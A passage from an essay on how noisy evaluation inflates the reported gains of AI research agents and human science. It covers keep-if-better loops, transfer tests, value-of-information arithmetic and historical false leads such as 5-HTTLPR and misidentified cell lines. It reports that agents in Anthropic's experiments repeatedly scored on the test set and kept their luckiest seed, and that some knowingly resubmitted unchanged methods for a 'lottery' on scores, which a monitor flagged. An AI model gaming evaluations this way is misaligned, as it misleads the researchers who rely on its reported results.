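A lucky result also affects what the loop accepts next, because later candidates must beat its inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Suppose an instruction with a true accuracy of 60% scores 75% on the selection set, and the loop keeps it. If a later instruction has a true accuracy of 65% and scores 65%, the loop rejects it, even though it is the better instruction.

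Lock-in blocks false improvements as well as real ones. If a series of changes has no effect and each score is an independent draw, the second score has a 50% chance of being the best so far and the twentieth has a 5% chance. A loop therefore accepts useless changes less often the longer it runs, but the incumbent's score stays inflated. With 16 items, the inflation in Hu and Tang's second study averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20.

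Some of their other results also fit lock-in. With 16 items, changes accepted in the first round overstated their gains by 9.1 points on average, almost exactly the 9.0 that the noise model gives. Changes accepted against an incumbent that had already won a round overstated theirs by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 that the model gives for a fresh selection set. When the incumbent's score is already inflated, it offsets part of the luck in the new candidate's score, so the candidate's gain is overstated by less.

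In the fully scored runs, the share of candidates that beat the incumbent on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20. The share that beat it on the held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%, which suggests that the loop was rejecting real improvements. But nearly all of those late gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about the standard error of the held-out score, so many may not have been real. No experiment isolated lock-in as the cause. Drawing a new selection set each round would keep the incumbent's lucky score from carrying over, but it did not increase the final gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it, with only three runs.

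The obvious remedy is to make the loop harder to convince. Hu and Tang tested three stricter rules with 16 selection items:

- A significance test accepts a candidate only if its lead over the incumbent passes the 5% level. Compared with simply keeping the better score, this gave up 7.4 points of held-out gain on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.
- Select-then-confirm chooses a candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. Over all tasks it ended 1.6 points behind, a difference that could be chance.
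- A calibrated threshold uses the shrinking formula, with an average and spread from earlier runs. It ended 2.1 points behind, which could also be chance.

None of the rules beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. The smaller model's results on TREC show how caution limited the gains. In eight runs, the significance test accepted two changes, neither harmful. The greedy rule accepted 22, four of them harmful, and gained more than twice as much. A bad edit to an instruction does little damage because a later round can replace it. Greedy acceptance would be riskier for choosing a research direction, where each acceptance commits people and computing time for months.

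It may be better to leave the loop unchanged and correct its final claim. To do this, Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late incumbent on 64 items that the loop had never used. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the 16-item loop had used. The loops' own scores had overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, and the check removed that bias. It also reduced the typical error (the root mean square) from 15.5 points to 5.7. This error is still about as large as the average real gain, so confirming an improvement of a few points would take several hundred items.

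The check works only if its data stay out of the selection process. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) describes an agent that redesigns a system for writing game strategies and keeps any version that scores higher on "held-out" random seeds. This makes those seeds a selection set, so a reader would need results on further seeds to know the true gain. Some of the gain is probably real, since efficiency in one game rose from 0.86 to over 3 with one of the models and replicate runs gave closely matching results.

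The top candidates in a ranking may score too closely to choose between them on score alone. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked an agent to improve a model of wildfires. Its two best candidates scored 0.6774 and 0.6767 overall, a difference well within the noise. But the score for northern forests, where large fires occur, fell by 0.086 with the first candidate and by only 0.004 with the second. Picking the candidate with the higher overall score would have damaged an important part of the model for no reliable gain. This is a single clear case, but it suggests that when candidates are nearly tied, it is better to compare them on the parts that matter most.

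### Autoresearch and the test on a larger model

Karpathy's autoresearch uses the same keep-if-better rule and produced one of the best-documented successes. In March 2026, its agent spent two days trying about 700 changes on a small language model and found about 20 that improved training. VentureBeat reported that one researcher asked whether so many experiments would eventually "spoil" the validation set, which is another form of the concern about selection.

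The agent beat its best score twenty times, which is somewhat reassuring. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and each score were an independent draw, it would have done so only about six times. But real scores don't fit that simple model, and even a loop that finds real improvements can exaggerate their size.

The test on a larger model is much stronger evidence. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the same 20 changes made a larger model train about 11% faster. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records training speeds in Karpathy's open-source project for building small language models. It shows that the agent worked on a model of depth 12 and that Karpathy applied its changes to one of depth 24, where the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 on eight H100 chips.

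A single run would not have been enough to establish this, because scores vary between identical runs. Karpathy ran the previous record's training command seven times, and the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Only four runs exceeded GPT-2's score of 0.2565. With the agent's changes, five identical runs averaged 0.2690, higher than any of the earlier seven, despite training on less data.

A new setting is a useful test because there is no reason to expect luck with one model, seed and validation text to carry over. A useless change that has a 5% chance of passing each of two tests has a 0.25% chance of passing both, if the tests' errors are independent. The agent had selected its changes using the small model's prediction error, while the leaderboard score combines 22 evaluations, so the second test could also expose a change that had lowered prediction error without making the model more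 capable.

The result applies to the 20 changes as a group. Some may contribute nothing, and one or two may do harm that the others outweigh. An earlier run had kept the lucky seed as an improvement, but it did not help when the agent tried it again in another session. A laboratory that wanted to build on one change would have to test it separately, by removing it from the larger model and retraining several times.

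The two models also shared most of their code, so the test is better evidence about slightly larger models of the same design than about very different ones. A transfer test loses its value if a team tries a method on ten new models and reports the best result, because the winner's curse applies to that result too.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

An Anthropic experiment from April 2026 tested transfer to less similar settings, with mixed results. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This imitates a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on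 correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could use the test set to choose which results to keep. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. No practical limit on submissions helped, because the agents budgeted their attempts and still found the same tricks. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many scores on the same test set, and the result needs to be checked on other data.

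Wen and colleagues took two methods that the agents had developed on chat data and tested them on maths and coding, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method, which originally scored 0.97, scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still double the human baseline. The second method scored 0.75 on maths and made coding performance worse. The best method's original score was clearly not just luck on one dataset, but it would have been a poor forecast of how well the method would work on coding.

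The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78 in the original experiment. The team tried only one idea at this scale, so the method that scored 0.97 apparently never had a production test.

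The original 0.78 could still be correct despite this failure. The method corrects the weak teacher's labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and in the production data those preferences were too faint to help much. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences too crudely, since they only asked the model to choose A or B. The method may have worked for the small models and still be useless to a laboratory that wants to train large ones.

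*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, tested transfer more systematically. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small models. For most of these behaviours, the agents tried 150 to 220 methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the best score among so many is "biased upwards".

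Some agents knowingly exploited this bias. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a better score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three for its task, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well.

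The study's design limited the damage from selection. The agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once and never saw an additional held-out benchmark. On that benchmark, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods, which made that benchmark a selection set too, so they kept a separate test for the end. In that test, another AI system talked with the model and tried to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

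The improvements also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic repeated the whole search and reports that the best method closed 82% of the gap to a perfect score in one run and 85% on average over several runs. A single lucky search is therefore an unlikely explanation, although each run's figure is still the best of many.

This is good evidence that methods found by agents can carry over to somewhat larger models, but the largest model in that test had only 14 billion parameters. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is the best score from more than 50 solutions the agent tried directly on this production-scale model, so we can't infer from it whether a method found on a small model would work at that scale.

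## Calculating what it costs to act on a false result

A laboratory that knows how often its agent's reported successes are false still has to decide whether to act on the next one. People mostly make this decision, even at OpenAI, which uses research agents heavily. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people there still judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning is a minimal share of what the agents write. Whoever decides has to weigh the gain from acting on a true report against the loss from acting on a false one, and both depend on what else the laboratory could do with the time.

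### The value of information

Because evidence doesn't change whether an idea works, it helps only if it leads someone to make a better choice. Decision theorists define the value of information as how much better a decision turns out, on average, when it can depend on the evidence.

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 2000), a reissue of a 1961 book, applies probability and utility theory to the economics of sampling, including how much data is worth collecting before a decision. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* illustrates the idea with a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest sealed bid. The company can work out its best bid from what it knows now, and the average profit that bid would bring. It can also work out its average profit if a spy told it the lowest rival bid before it chose its own. The difference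 between the two averages is the most it should pay the spy.

The University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, derives some limits from this definition. Information is worth nothing if the decision would be the same without it. It is never worth more than perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, and never worth less than zero, because at worst the decision-maker ignores it. The last limit assumes that the decision-maker knows how unreliable the information is, so a laboratory that trusts an unreliable agent can end up worse off than if it had never run the experiment.

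### A choice between two directions

Suppose a laboratory has eight weeks of capacity, which it can give to direction A or direction B. A has a 20% chance of working and is worth $500,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. B has an expected value of $120,000. An agent can test A for $2,000, and it reports success on 90% of ideas that work. Assume for now that if the laboratory chooses A, it learns whether A works only when the eight weeks are over.

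The price of the test is realistic. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agent time per day in October, at list prices.

Without the test, A is worth 20% of $500,000, or $100,000 on average. That is less than B's $120,000, so the laboratory picks B.

Now suppose the laboratory runs the test, and the agent has a false positive rate of 5%. In 100 such choices, the agent would report 18 true successes and 4 false ones. The laboratory would pick A in those 22 cases and B in the other 78. The 18 true successes would bring in $9 million, the 4 false ones would bring in nothing, and the 78 choices of B would bring in $9.36 million. The total would be $18.36 million, or $183,600 per choice. Always picking B would bring in $120,000 per choice, so the test is worth $63,600 per choice, or $61,600 after subtracting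 its $2,000 cost.

With a false positive rate of 30%, the agent would report 24 false successes instead of 4, and the laboratory would pick B only 58 times. The average would fall to $159,600, making the test worth $39,600. With a perfect test, the laboratory would pick A in exactly the 20 cases where A works, for an average of $196,000, so that test would be worth $76,000.

The same calculation can be written as a formula:

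value of the test = (prior × detection rate × what A gains over B if it works) − ((1 − prior) × false positive rate × value of B)

With the numbers above, the first part is 0.2 × 0.9 × $380,000 = $68,400. The second part is the false positive rate multiplied by $96,000 (0.8 × $120,000). Each percentage point increase in the false positive rate therefore reduces the value of the test by $960.

| False positive rate | Share of reported successes that are true | Value of the test, before its cost |
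|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | $63,600 |
| 30% | 43% | $39,600 |
| 50% | 31% | $20,400 |
| 80% | 22% | $0 |

A reported success should move the laboratory from B to A only if it raises A's chance of working above 24%, because 24% of $500,000 is $120,000. By Bayes' theorem, that requires a false positive rate below about 71%. Above that rate, the laboratory should pick B whatever the agent reports, so the $2,000 is wasted.

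The break-even rate of 71% is high because the prior of 20% already made A almost as good a choice as B, so even weak evidence could change the decision. If A had a 5% chance of working and everything else stayed the same, the break-even rate would be 15%. A report from the agent with a 30% false positive rate would then be worthless, while one from the agent with a 5% rate would still be worth $11,400. An agent that is good enough for choosing among plausible ideas may therefore be useless for evaluating unlikely ones.

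The zero in the last row of the table applies to a laboratory that knows the agent's false positive rate is 80% and ignores its reports. If the laboratory instead wrongly believes the rate is 5% and acts on every reported success, it earns $111,600 on average, $8,400 less than if it had picked B without testing. It also pays the $2,000 for a test it expected to bring in over $60,000.

### False positives and missed ideas

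In this example, missing a working idea costs more than pursuing a false one. If A works and the agent reports that it doesn't, the laboratory gets $120,000 instead of $500,000, a loss of $380,000. A false positive costs it $120,000. These two errors make the test worth less than the $76,000 that perfect information would be worth. Missed ideas happen in 2% of tests and cost an average of $7,600 per test. False positives cost an average of $4,800 per test when the false positive rate is 5% and $28,800 when it is 30%.

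An agent that reports fewer false successes can therefore still be the worse one to use. Liu's tests on simulated investment returns provide both rates for three agents, with and without a strict statistical standard in their instructions. This table puts those rates into the A-or-B example:

| | Value of the test, ordinary instructions | Value of the test, strict instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $23,600 | $31,300 |
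| GPT-6.1 Sol | $28,000 | $4,600 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $21,600 | $10,400 |

The strict standard makes Opus more useful and the other two agents much less useful, because those two then find so few real signals that the test rarely leads the laboratory to choose A. Liu's task was narrow, so the dollar figures are only illustrative. The ranking could also change with the stakes. If A, when it works, were worth only a little more than B, the laboratory would lose little by missing a real signal, and the strict standard would look better for every agent.

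### What a single false positive costs

The averages above are right for deciding whether to run the test. But once the agent reports a false success and the laboratory chooses A, the loss is much larger. The laboratory gets nothing from eight weeks that would otherwise have produced $120,000 on average, which is 60 times the cost of the task.

A laboratory can't know at the time whether a reported success is false, so it has to weight this loss by its probability. For the agent with a 30% false positive rate, 57% of reported successes are false, and the loss weighted by that probability is about $69,000. The laboratory should still choose A. That choice will be wrong more often than right, but the 43% of reported successes that are true raise A's expected value to $214,000, which is more than the laboratory would expect from staying with B.

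The laboratory loses less if it finds the error earlier. If it finds the error after w weeks and switches to B, and B's value is proportional to the time left, each lost week costs an eighth of $120,000. The total loss is $15,000 × w, or $30,000 after two weeks and $75,000 after five. At $3,000 per working day, the loss exceeds the cost of the task before the end of the first day.

Many projects don't lose value so evenly. If B is a paper that needs seven weeks of work and is due in eight, the laboratory can spend one week on a false lead without losing anything, but spending two weeks loses all of B's value. If most of B's value comes from its first month, losing the last four weeks does little harm. Clean-up also counts as lost time. If it takes a week to remove the false result from shared code and rerun the experiments that relied on it, w is the time to discovery plus one week.

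The loss could also exceed $120,000, because the example covers only eight weeks. If the laboratory still believes in A after that and spends another eight weeks on it, passing up a second alternative as good as B, the loss doubles to $240,000.

The multiple of 60 depends on the price of the task as well as the size of the loss. If the test had cost $15, which is what Sakana's kernels cost in model fees, the same loss would be 8,000 times the price of the task. The multiple will therefore rise as agents get cheaper, even if the losses stay the same. It is a useful reminder that a cheap experiment can lead to a large loss, but decisions should rest on the loss in dollars or weeks.

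### Counting each loss once

The loss from acting on a false positive does not include salaries that the laboratory would have paid anyway. Suppose it pays its researchers $50,000 over the eight weeks, whether they work on B or follow the false lead. With B, it would have ended up with $120,000 minus $50,000, or $70,000. With the false lead, it ends up at minus $50,000. The difference is $120,000, the full amount B would have produced. It is easy to add the $50,000 in salaries to this and report a loss of $170,000, which counts the same loss twice.

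When a laboratory's capacity is scarce, the wasted follow-up work and the abandoned alternative are the same loss and should be counted only once. The laboratory can estimate this loss as the value of what it would otherwise have produced in the weeks spent on the follow-up. If it can't estimate that value, it can use what those weeks cost, assuming its ordinary projects are worth at least what it spends on them.

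The laboratory also loses any money it spends only because it chose A. If A requires $40,000 of rented computing time that B doesn't, a false positive that nobody discovers costs $160,000. This total excludes the $2,000 for the agent's test because the laboratory pays it whether the report is true or false.

Agent use adds to the loss only if A takes more of it than B would have. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $96,000 of agent time in eight five-day weeks. None of that adds to the loss if B would have taken the same amount, but if A takes twice as much as B would have, half of A's agent cost does.

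All this assumes that the capacity has another good use. Computing capacity seems to have one at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security restrictions on its Astra models cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on that class of model by 59.2% in a week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI says this is consistent with researchers finding other uses for the compute. The figures don't show how valuable those uses were, and an hour of compute may have been worth less there than in the Astra work, which researchers had presumably preferred. But the figures suggest that a false lead at such a company displaces other experiments, since the chips would not have sat idle.

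### When the loss is many times the cost of the task

A strong alternative, slow discovery of the error, expensive follow-up and many dependent projects make the loss from one false positive a large multiple of the task's $2,000 cost. The table shows this multiple for different values of B and different amounts of lost time, with everything else in the example unchanged.

| Value of B | 1 week lost | 4 weeks lost | 8 weeks lost |
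|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2.5 | 10 | 20 |
| $120,000 | 7.5 | 30 | 60 |
| $400,000 | 25 | 100 | 200 |

Changing these two assumptions alone moves the multiple from 2.5 to 200. Both are hard to estimate, so a laboratory that wants to know what its false positives cost should work on them before refining anything else.

The table compares a false report with a correct one, which would have sent the laboratory to B. If B is worth $40,000, the false positive costs $40,000 by that comparison. It costs nothing compared with never running the test, because A is worth $100,000 on average and the laboratory would have picked it anyway. The first comparison is right for judging how much a better agent would be worth, and the second for judging how much damage the agent has done.

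The loss from a false positive is limited, because the laboratory won't give up B if B is valuable enough. With a false positive rate of 30%, a reported success raises A's expected value to $214,000, so the laboratory should stay with B if B is worth more than that. If it does, a single false positive can cost it at most $214,000 in lost alternatives over the eight weeks, or 107 times the cost of the task. With a rate of 5%, the limit is $409,000, or about 205 times the cost of the task. A more reliable agent can therefore cause larger individual losses, though less often, because people will abandon better projects on the strength of its reports.

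Expensive follow-up also raises both the cost of a false positive and the chance of success that A needs to be worth choosing. Suppose A requires $100,000 of extra computing time. An undiscovered false positive now costs $220,000, or 110 times the cost of the task, and the laboratory should choose A only if its chance of working is above 44%. The 5% agent's reported successes are true 82% of the time, well above that threshold. The 30% agent's are true 43% of the time, just below it, so its test, which was worth $39,600, is now worth nothing.

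Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, modelled drug development as a series of decisions in which candidates pass from early discovery to preclinical studies and then to clinical trials. The cost per surviving candidate rises at each stage, and failures account for most of the cost of research and development. A cheap laboratory test that wrongly passes a candidate can therefore lead to a clinical trial that costs far more than the test. Scannell and Bosley note that companies therefore often try to maximize the share of advancing candidates that will succeed. An AI laboratory faces the same kind of escalation when it uses a cheap agent result in a large training run.

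Dependants are the other people, teams or agents that change their plans because of the result. Teams that would have done the same work anyway don't count. If three more teams each drop a $120,000 project to build on A and never find the error, the total loss is $480,000, or 240 times the cost of the task.

A quick correction limits even this loss. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI, which drew on the collection's revision history. Outside mathematicians had only a day to start building on the withdrawn results.

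### When the loss is small

A false positive costs little when the laboratory's options are nearly equal. Suppose A and B are two versions of the same training method. A is worth $130,000 if its improvement is real and $110,000 if it isn't, and B is worth $120,000. A false positive now costs $10,000, even if nobody ever discovers it, which is five times the $2,000 cost of the test. The prior is still 20%, so even a perfect test would be worth only $2,000. The actual test, with its 5% false positive rate, is worth $1,400, so the laboratory should pick B without running it.

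The same reasoning applies to a gain that is real but exaggerated. The loss is B's value minus A's true value. If the agent's report leads the laboratory to expect $500,000 from A and A is worth only $100,000, the laboratory loses $20,000 by choosing it. If A is worth $150,000, the laboratory is $30,000 better off than with B, even though the report overstated A's value more than threefold. For example, Anthropic's best weak-to-strong method did about half as well on coding as on its original data but still beat the human baseline, so a team that adopted it for coding would still have gained, though less than it expected.

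Parallel work can also reduce the loss, if the laboratory can follow A without stopping B. If agents can do the follow-up on A for $10,000 while the laboratory's people continue with B, a false positive costs $10,000 instead of $120,000. This has become more practical now that, according to The Rundown AI, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. But it works only while there is spare computing capacity. If the agents working on A take chips away from B, part of B's value is lost again. OpenAI describes compute as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

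Splitting a fixed capacity between two directions reduces the possible gain as well as the possible loss. If the laboratory responds to a reported success by moving only a quarter of its effort to A, it loses $30,000 when the report is false. If both directions produce value in proportion to effort, it also gains only a quarter as much when the report is true. Splitting makes sense when a small effort on A can show whether A works, and the laboratory can move everyone else to A if it does.

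The most useful protection is a next step that exposes the error. Suppose the first two weeks of work on A would always reveal whether it works. A false positive then costs $30,000, or 15 times the cost of the task. The laboratory's best plan without the agent also changes. It can start on A, continue if A works, and otherwise switch to B with six weeks left. This plan is worth $172,000 on average, compared with $120,000 for going straight to B.

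The agent's test is worth much less here because the laboratory already has a good way to find out whether A will fail. The test's value falls from $63,600 to $15,200 at a false positive rate of 5%, and from $39,600 to $9,200 at a rate of 30%. Without a test, starting with A is still the better plan as long as the work would reveal a failure within about six weeks. A laboratory in this position loses little by acting on a doubtful report, provided it stops when the next step fails.

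The next step has to be one that can fail if the first result is false. Scannell and Bosley note that companies judge nearly all decisions in drug research by the next stage, since only candidates that survive every stage face the regulator. If discovery scores agree closely with preclinical scores but hardly predict approval, the early choices will look successful even though the surviving candidates are little more likely to be approved than the ones the company dropped. A research agent's follow-up experiment can mislead in the same way if it reuses the flawed evaluation code or leaked data behind the first result. The laboratory would then assume it would discover the error in two weeks, when the error could go unnoticed for all eight.

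## What false leads in human science cost

The cost of a false positive depends heavily on how much work people build on it and how long they take to find the error. Research agents are too new to show how widely these two numbers can vary, but human scientists have followed false leads for decades, and several groups have counted the work that came afterwards. Four cases show the range:

| Claim | Later work | Time to correction | What exposed the error |
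|---|---|---|---|
| A variant of a serotonin gene raises the risk of depression | At least 450 studies | 13 years to a strong warning, 23 to a near-conclusive test | Much larger samples |
| Certain cell lines come from a particular tissue | 32,755 papers | Still incomplete after 50 years | Genetic identification |
| The findings of 180 medical papers that journals later retracted | 851 patient studies citing them | A median of 21 months in a later sample of trials | Retractions, mostly begun by journals |
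| New optimizers train language models up to twice as fast | At least five papers with the same weak baseline | About two years | Fair tuning of the old optimizer |

These citation counts are only a rough guide to the amount of follow-up work. Researchers often use them because databases record citations, but a scientist may cite a paper as background or to disagree with it. The counts also leave out unpublished failed attempts to build on a false result.

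### The serotonin transporter gene

The most common antidepressants act on the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the signalling chemical serotonin back into brain cells. In 1996 researchers reported that people with depression often had an unusual version of 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA in the gene for this protein. Slate Star Codex's *5-HTTLPR* (2019), an essay on a psychiatrist's blog, describes the research that followed. Dozens of groups tried to repeat the finding. Others took it as true and looked for a mechanism, and seven studies reported effects on the amygdala, a part of the brain that processes negative emotions. Researchers then linked the variant to insomnia, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and a tendency to nostalgia.

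In 2003 a paper in *Science* reported that stressful events were more likely to lead to depression in people with one version of the serotonin transporter gene. By 2017 other researchers had cited that paper more than 4,000 times and published about 100 further studies of the same link (Dryden, 2017). That is about one study for every 40 citations, so a citation count can greatly exaggerate the amount of follow-up work.

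In 2019 Border and colleagues tested 5-HTTLPR and 17 other genes that researchers had proposed as causes of depression, using data from more than 600,000 people. According to Slate Star Codex, they found no effect of any of these genes on depression and counted 450 earlier studies of 5-HTTLPR, most of them positive.

So many studies could be wrong because their samples were too small. Detecting even one of the strongest known genetic influences on depression takes a study of about 34,000 people, but the median earlier study had 345. A significant result from such a small sample was almost certainly luck. The new findings that journals published were also nearly all positive. Among 103 studies of how genes and environment combine to cause depression and other conditions, published between 2000 and 2009, 96% of the new findings were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the attempts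 to replicate earlier ones.

Crude measurement of depression probably doesn't explain why the 2019 study found no such effects, though some defenders of the older work argued that it hides them in very large studies. The sample was large enough to detect effects of the size reported earlier even if half of the diagnoses had been random. The 2019 result doesn't rule out an effect of the gene on insomnia or the amygdala, but it removes the main reason for suspecting one.

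Warnings came long before 2019. The first failed replication appeared in 2005, and a 2009 meta-analysis, which pooled the results of earlier studies, found no effect. But other meta-analyses did find one, so many readers may have concluded that the question was controversial. New studies of the gene kept appearing even after the 2019 test.

At least 46 of the 450 studies were replication attempts, which checked the original finding rather than building on it. If each of the other 400 or so took one researcher six months, which is only a guess, they add up to about 200 years of work. The loss from the original false positive was probably smaller, because many of these researchers would otherwise have studied another candidate gene in an equally small sample. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression, with few robust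 findings. The belief that small studies of single genes could find the causes of depression wasted more research than this one false positive did.

Companies also used the gene in tests that claim to predict which antidepressant will suit a patient. One such company sold for $410 million, and a test can cost a patient up to $2,000. The false positive doesn't account for the whole $410 million, because GeneSight, one of the most popular tests, uses seven genes, and five of them concern how the liver breaks down drugs.

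### Misidentified cell lines

Biologists do many experiments on cell lines, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The most famous line, HeLa, came from a cancer patient named Henrietta Lacks in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. As *Genetic Insights into the Economic Toll of Cell Line Misidentification* (2026) recounts, Stanley Gartler showed in 1967 that HeLa cells had replaced the cells in 18 other lines. His colleagues reacted with disbelief and resentment.

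Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, searched for papers that used any of 451 misidentified cell lines with no known genuine stock. They found 32,755, which other researchers had cited more than 500,000 times. More than half of the papers dated from 2000 or later, when biologists had known about the problem for over 30 years, and the number published each year was still growing.

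Reporting that a cell line was misidentified did little to stop researchers from using it. Horbach and Halffman followed three cases in detail. ALVA-31, supposedly a new prostate cancer line, was identical to an existing one. A group of lines supposedly from the thymus, an organ of the immune system, came from a liver cancer. JCA-1, another supposed prostate line, came from a bladder cancer. Of the 189 papers they found on these lines, 83 appeared after someone had reported the error. Of the 18 later papers on JCA-1, only three gave any sign that the researchers knew about the error.

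Many of the 32,755 papers may still have reached correct conclusions. Up to a tenth may have been counted by mistake, and some experiments would work with almost any human cells. Confusing two prostate cancer lines may also do little harm, but it can invalidate a check. One team that had used ALVA-31 repeated its experiment on PC-3 to show that the result did not depend on the type of cell. ALVA-31 and PC-3 were the same cells under different names, so matching results could not show this.

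A reliable genetic test of a cell line's identity has existed since 2001, but many laboratories don't use it. *Cell line authentication* (2022) reports a publisher's check of 4,138 human cell lines in manuscripts submitted over three years. About 65% of the manuscripts were submitted without valid proof of the cells' identity, and 216 of the lines (5.2%) were misidentified. A public database now lists 126 of those as having no genuine stock, so a search for their names would catch them. Laboratories skip the test partly because they would have to pay for it and risk losing their own results, while most of the benefit would go to others.

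### Patients in retracted trials

In *Retractions in the medical literature*, Steen (2011) tried to measure how many patients flawed studies put at risk. Of 788 retracted papers from 2000 to 2010, 180 described new research on people or fresh human tissue. These studies treated 9,189 patients. Another 851 studies that cited at least one of them treated 70,501, nearly eight times as many.

Studies that cite a flawed study might have treated most of their patients anyway, so it doesn't follow that each patient in the flawed study leads to eight more in follow-up studies. Retraction Watch's *No academic matter* (2011) also questions how much harm the retracted studies did. Scott Reuben, an anesthesiologist who went to prison for fraud, invented many of his patients, and the drugs he wrote about were approved painkillers in ordinary use. Nobody knows whether his papers led doctors to undertreat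 pain after surgery.

In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included data from at least one of them in a meta-analysis. They recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect changed direction in 8.4% of them and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. In about four fifths, neither happened, usually because other trials supported the same conclusion.

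A decision-maker needs to know whether the false result changed a conclusion. The conclusions of 68 reviews changed substantially, and 157 guideline documents for doctors cited those reviews. The figure of 157 overstates the harm, since at least one of the guidelines did not use the affected result.

The median trial was retracted 21.3 months after publication, and a quarter stayed in the literature for more than seven years. Retraction did not always end a trial's influence, since 38% of the reviews included at least one trial that had been retracted before the review appeared. But a retracted result can still be true. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* follows a widely cited paper that *Nature* published and later retracted, and notes that the scientific question appears far from settled.

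### Optimizers that were supposed to be twice as fast

An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer for language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists about ten rivals whose inventors claimed speedups of 1.4 to 3 times, most often 2. A speedup of 2 means the model needs half as much training data to reach the same prediction error.

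Much of this advantage came from poor settings for AdamW. At least five of the papers used the same training recipe, from OpenAI's GPT-3, for a model of about 100 million parameters. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. A rival optimizer could therefore seem to double the speed of training without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW. Later papers that copied the recipe used the same weak baseline.

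For a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. They compared the models only at the end of training, because the ranking can reverse late in training. None of the other optimizers was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and the speedup from the best ones fell to about 1.1 times for a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

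The size of the real gain is still disputed. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) argues that the advantage shrinks only if researchers adjust the settings badly as models grow, and reports a steady speedup of about 1.4 times up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) reports a speedup of 1.4 to 1.7 times for Muon, one of the leading new optimizers. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), which keeps the original study's settings for its baselines, again finds a speedup of only about 10% for Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, but 20–30% for an improved version. The best new optimizers are therefore faster, but the claim that they were twice as fast was a false positive about the size of the gain.

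That difference can decide whether switching optimizers is worthwhile. Suppose a training run costs $1 million with AdamW, and adapting the company's software to a new optimizer costs $200,000. A speedup of 2 would save $500,000, for a net gain of $300,000. A speedup of 1.4 would save about $286,000, for a net gain of $86,000. A speedup of 1.1 would save only about $91,000, for a net loss of $109,000.

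Few companies seem to have lost money this way, because most large developers kept using AdamW, although the Chinese model Kimi K2 was trained with a version of Muon. But Wen and colleagues believe that unfair comparisons also undermined confidence in new optimizers. If so, some developers may have passed up a real improvement because exaggerated claims had led them to stop believing reports of large ones.

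### The Alzheimer's paper

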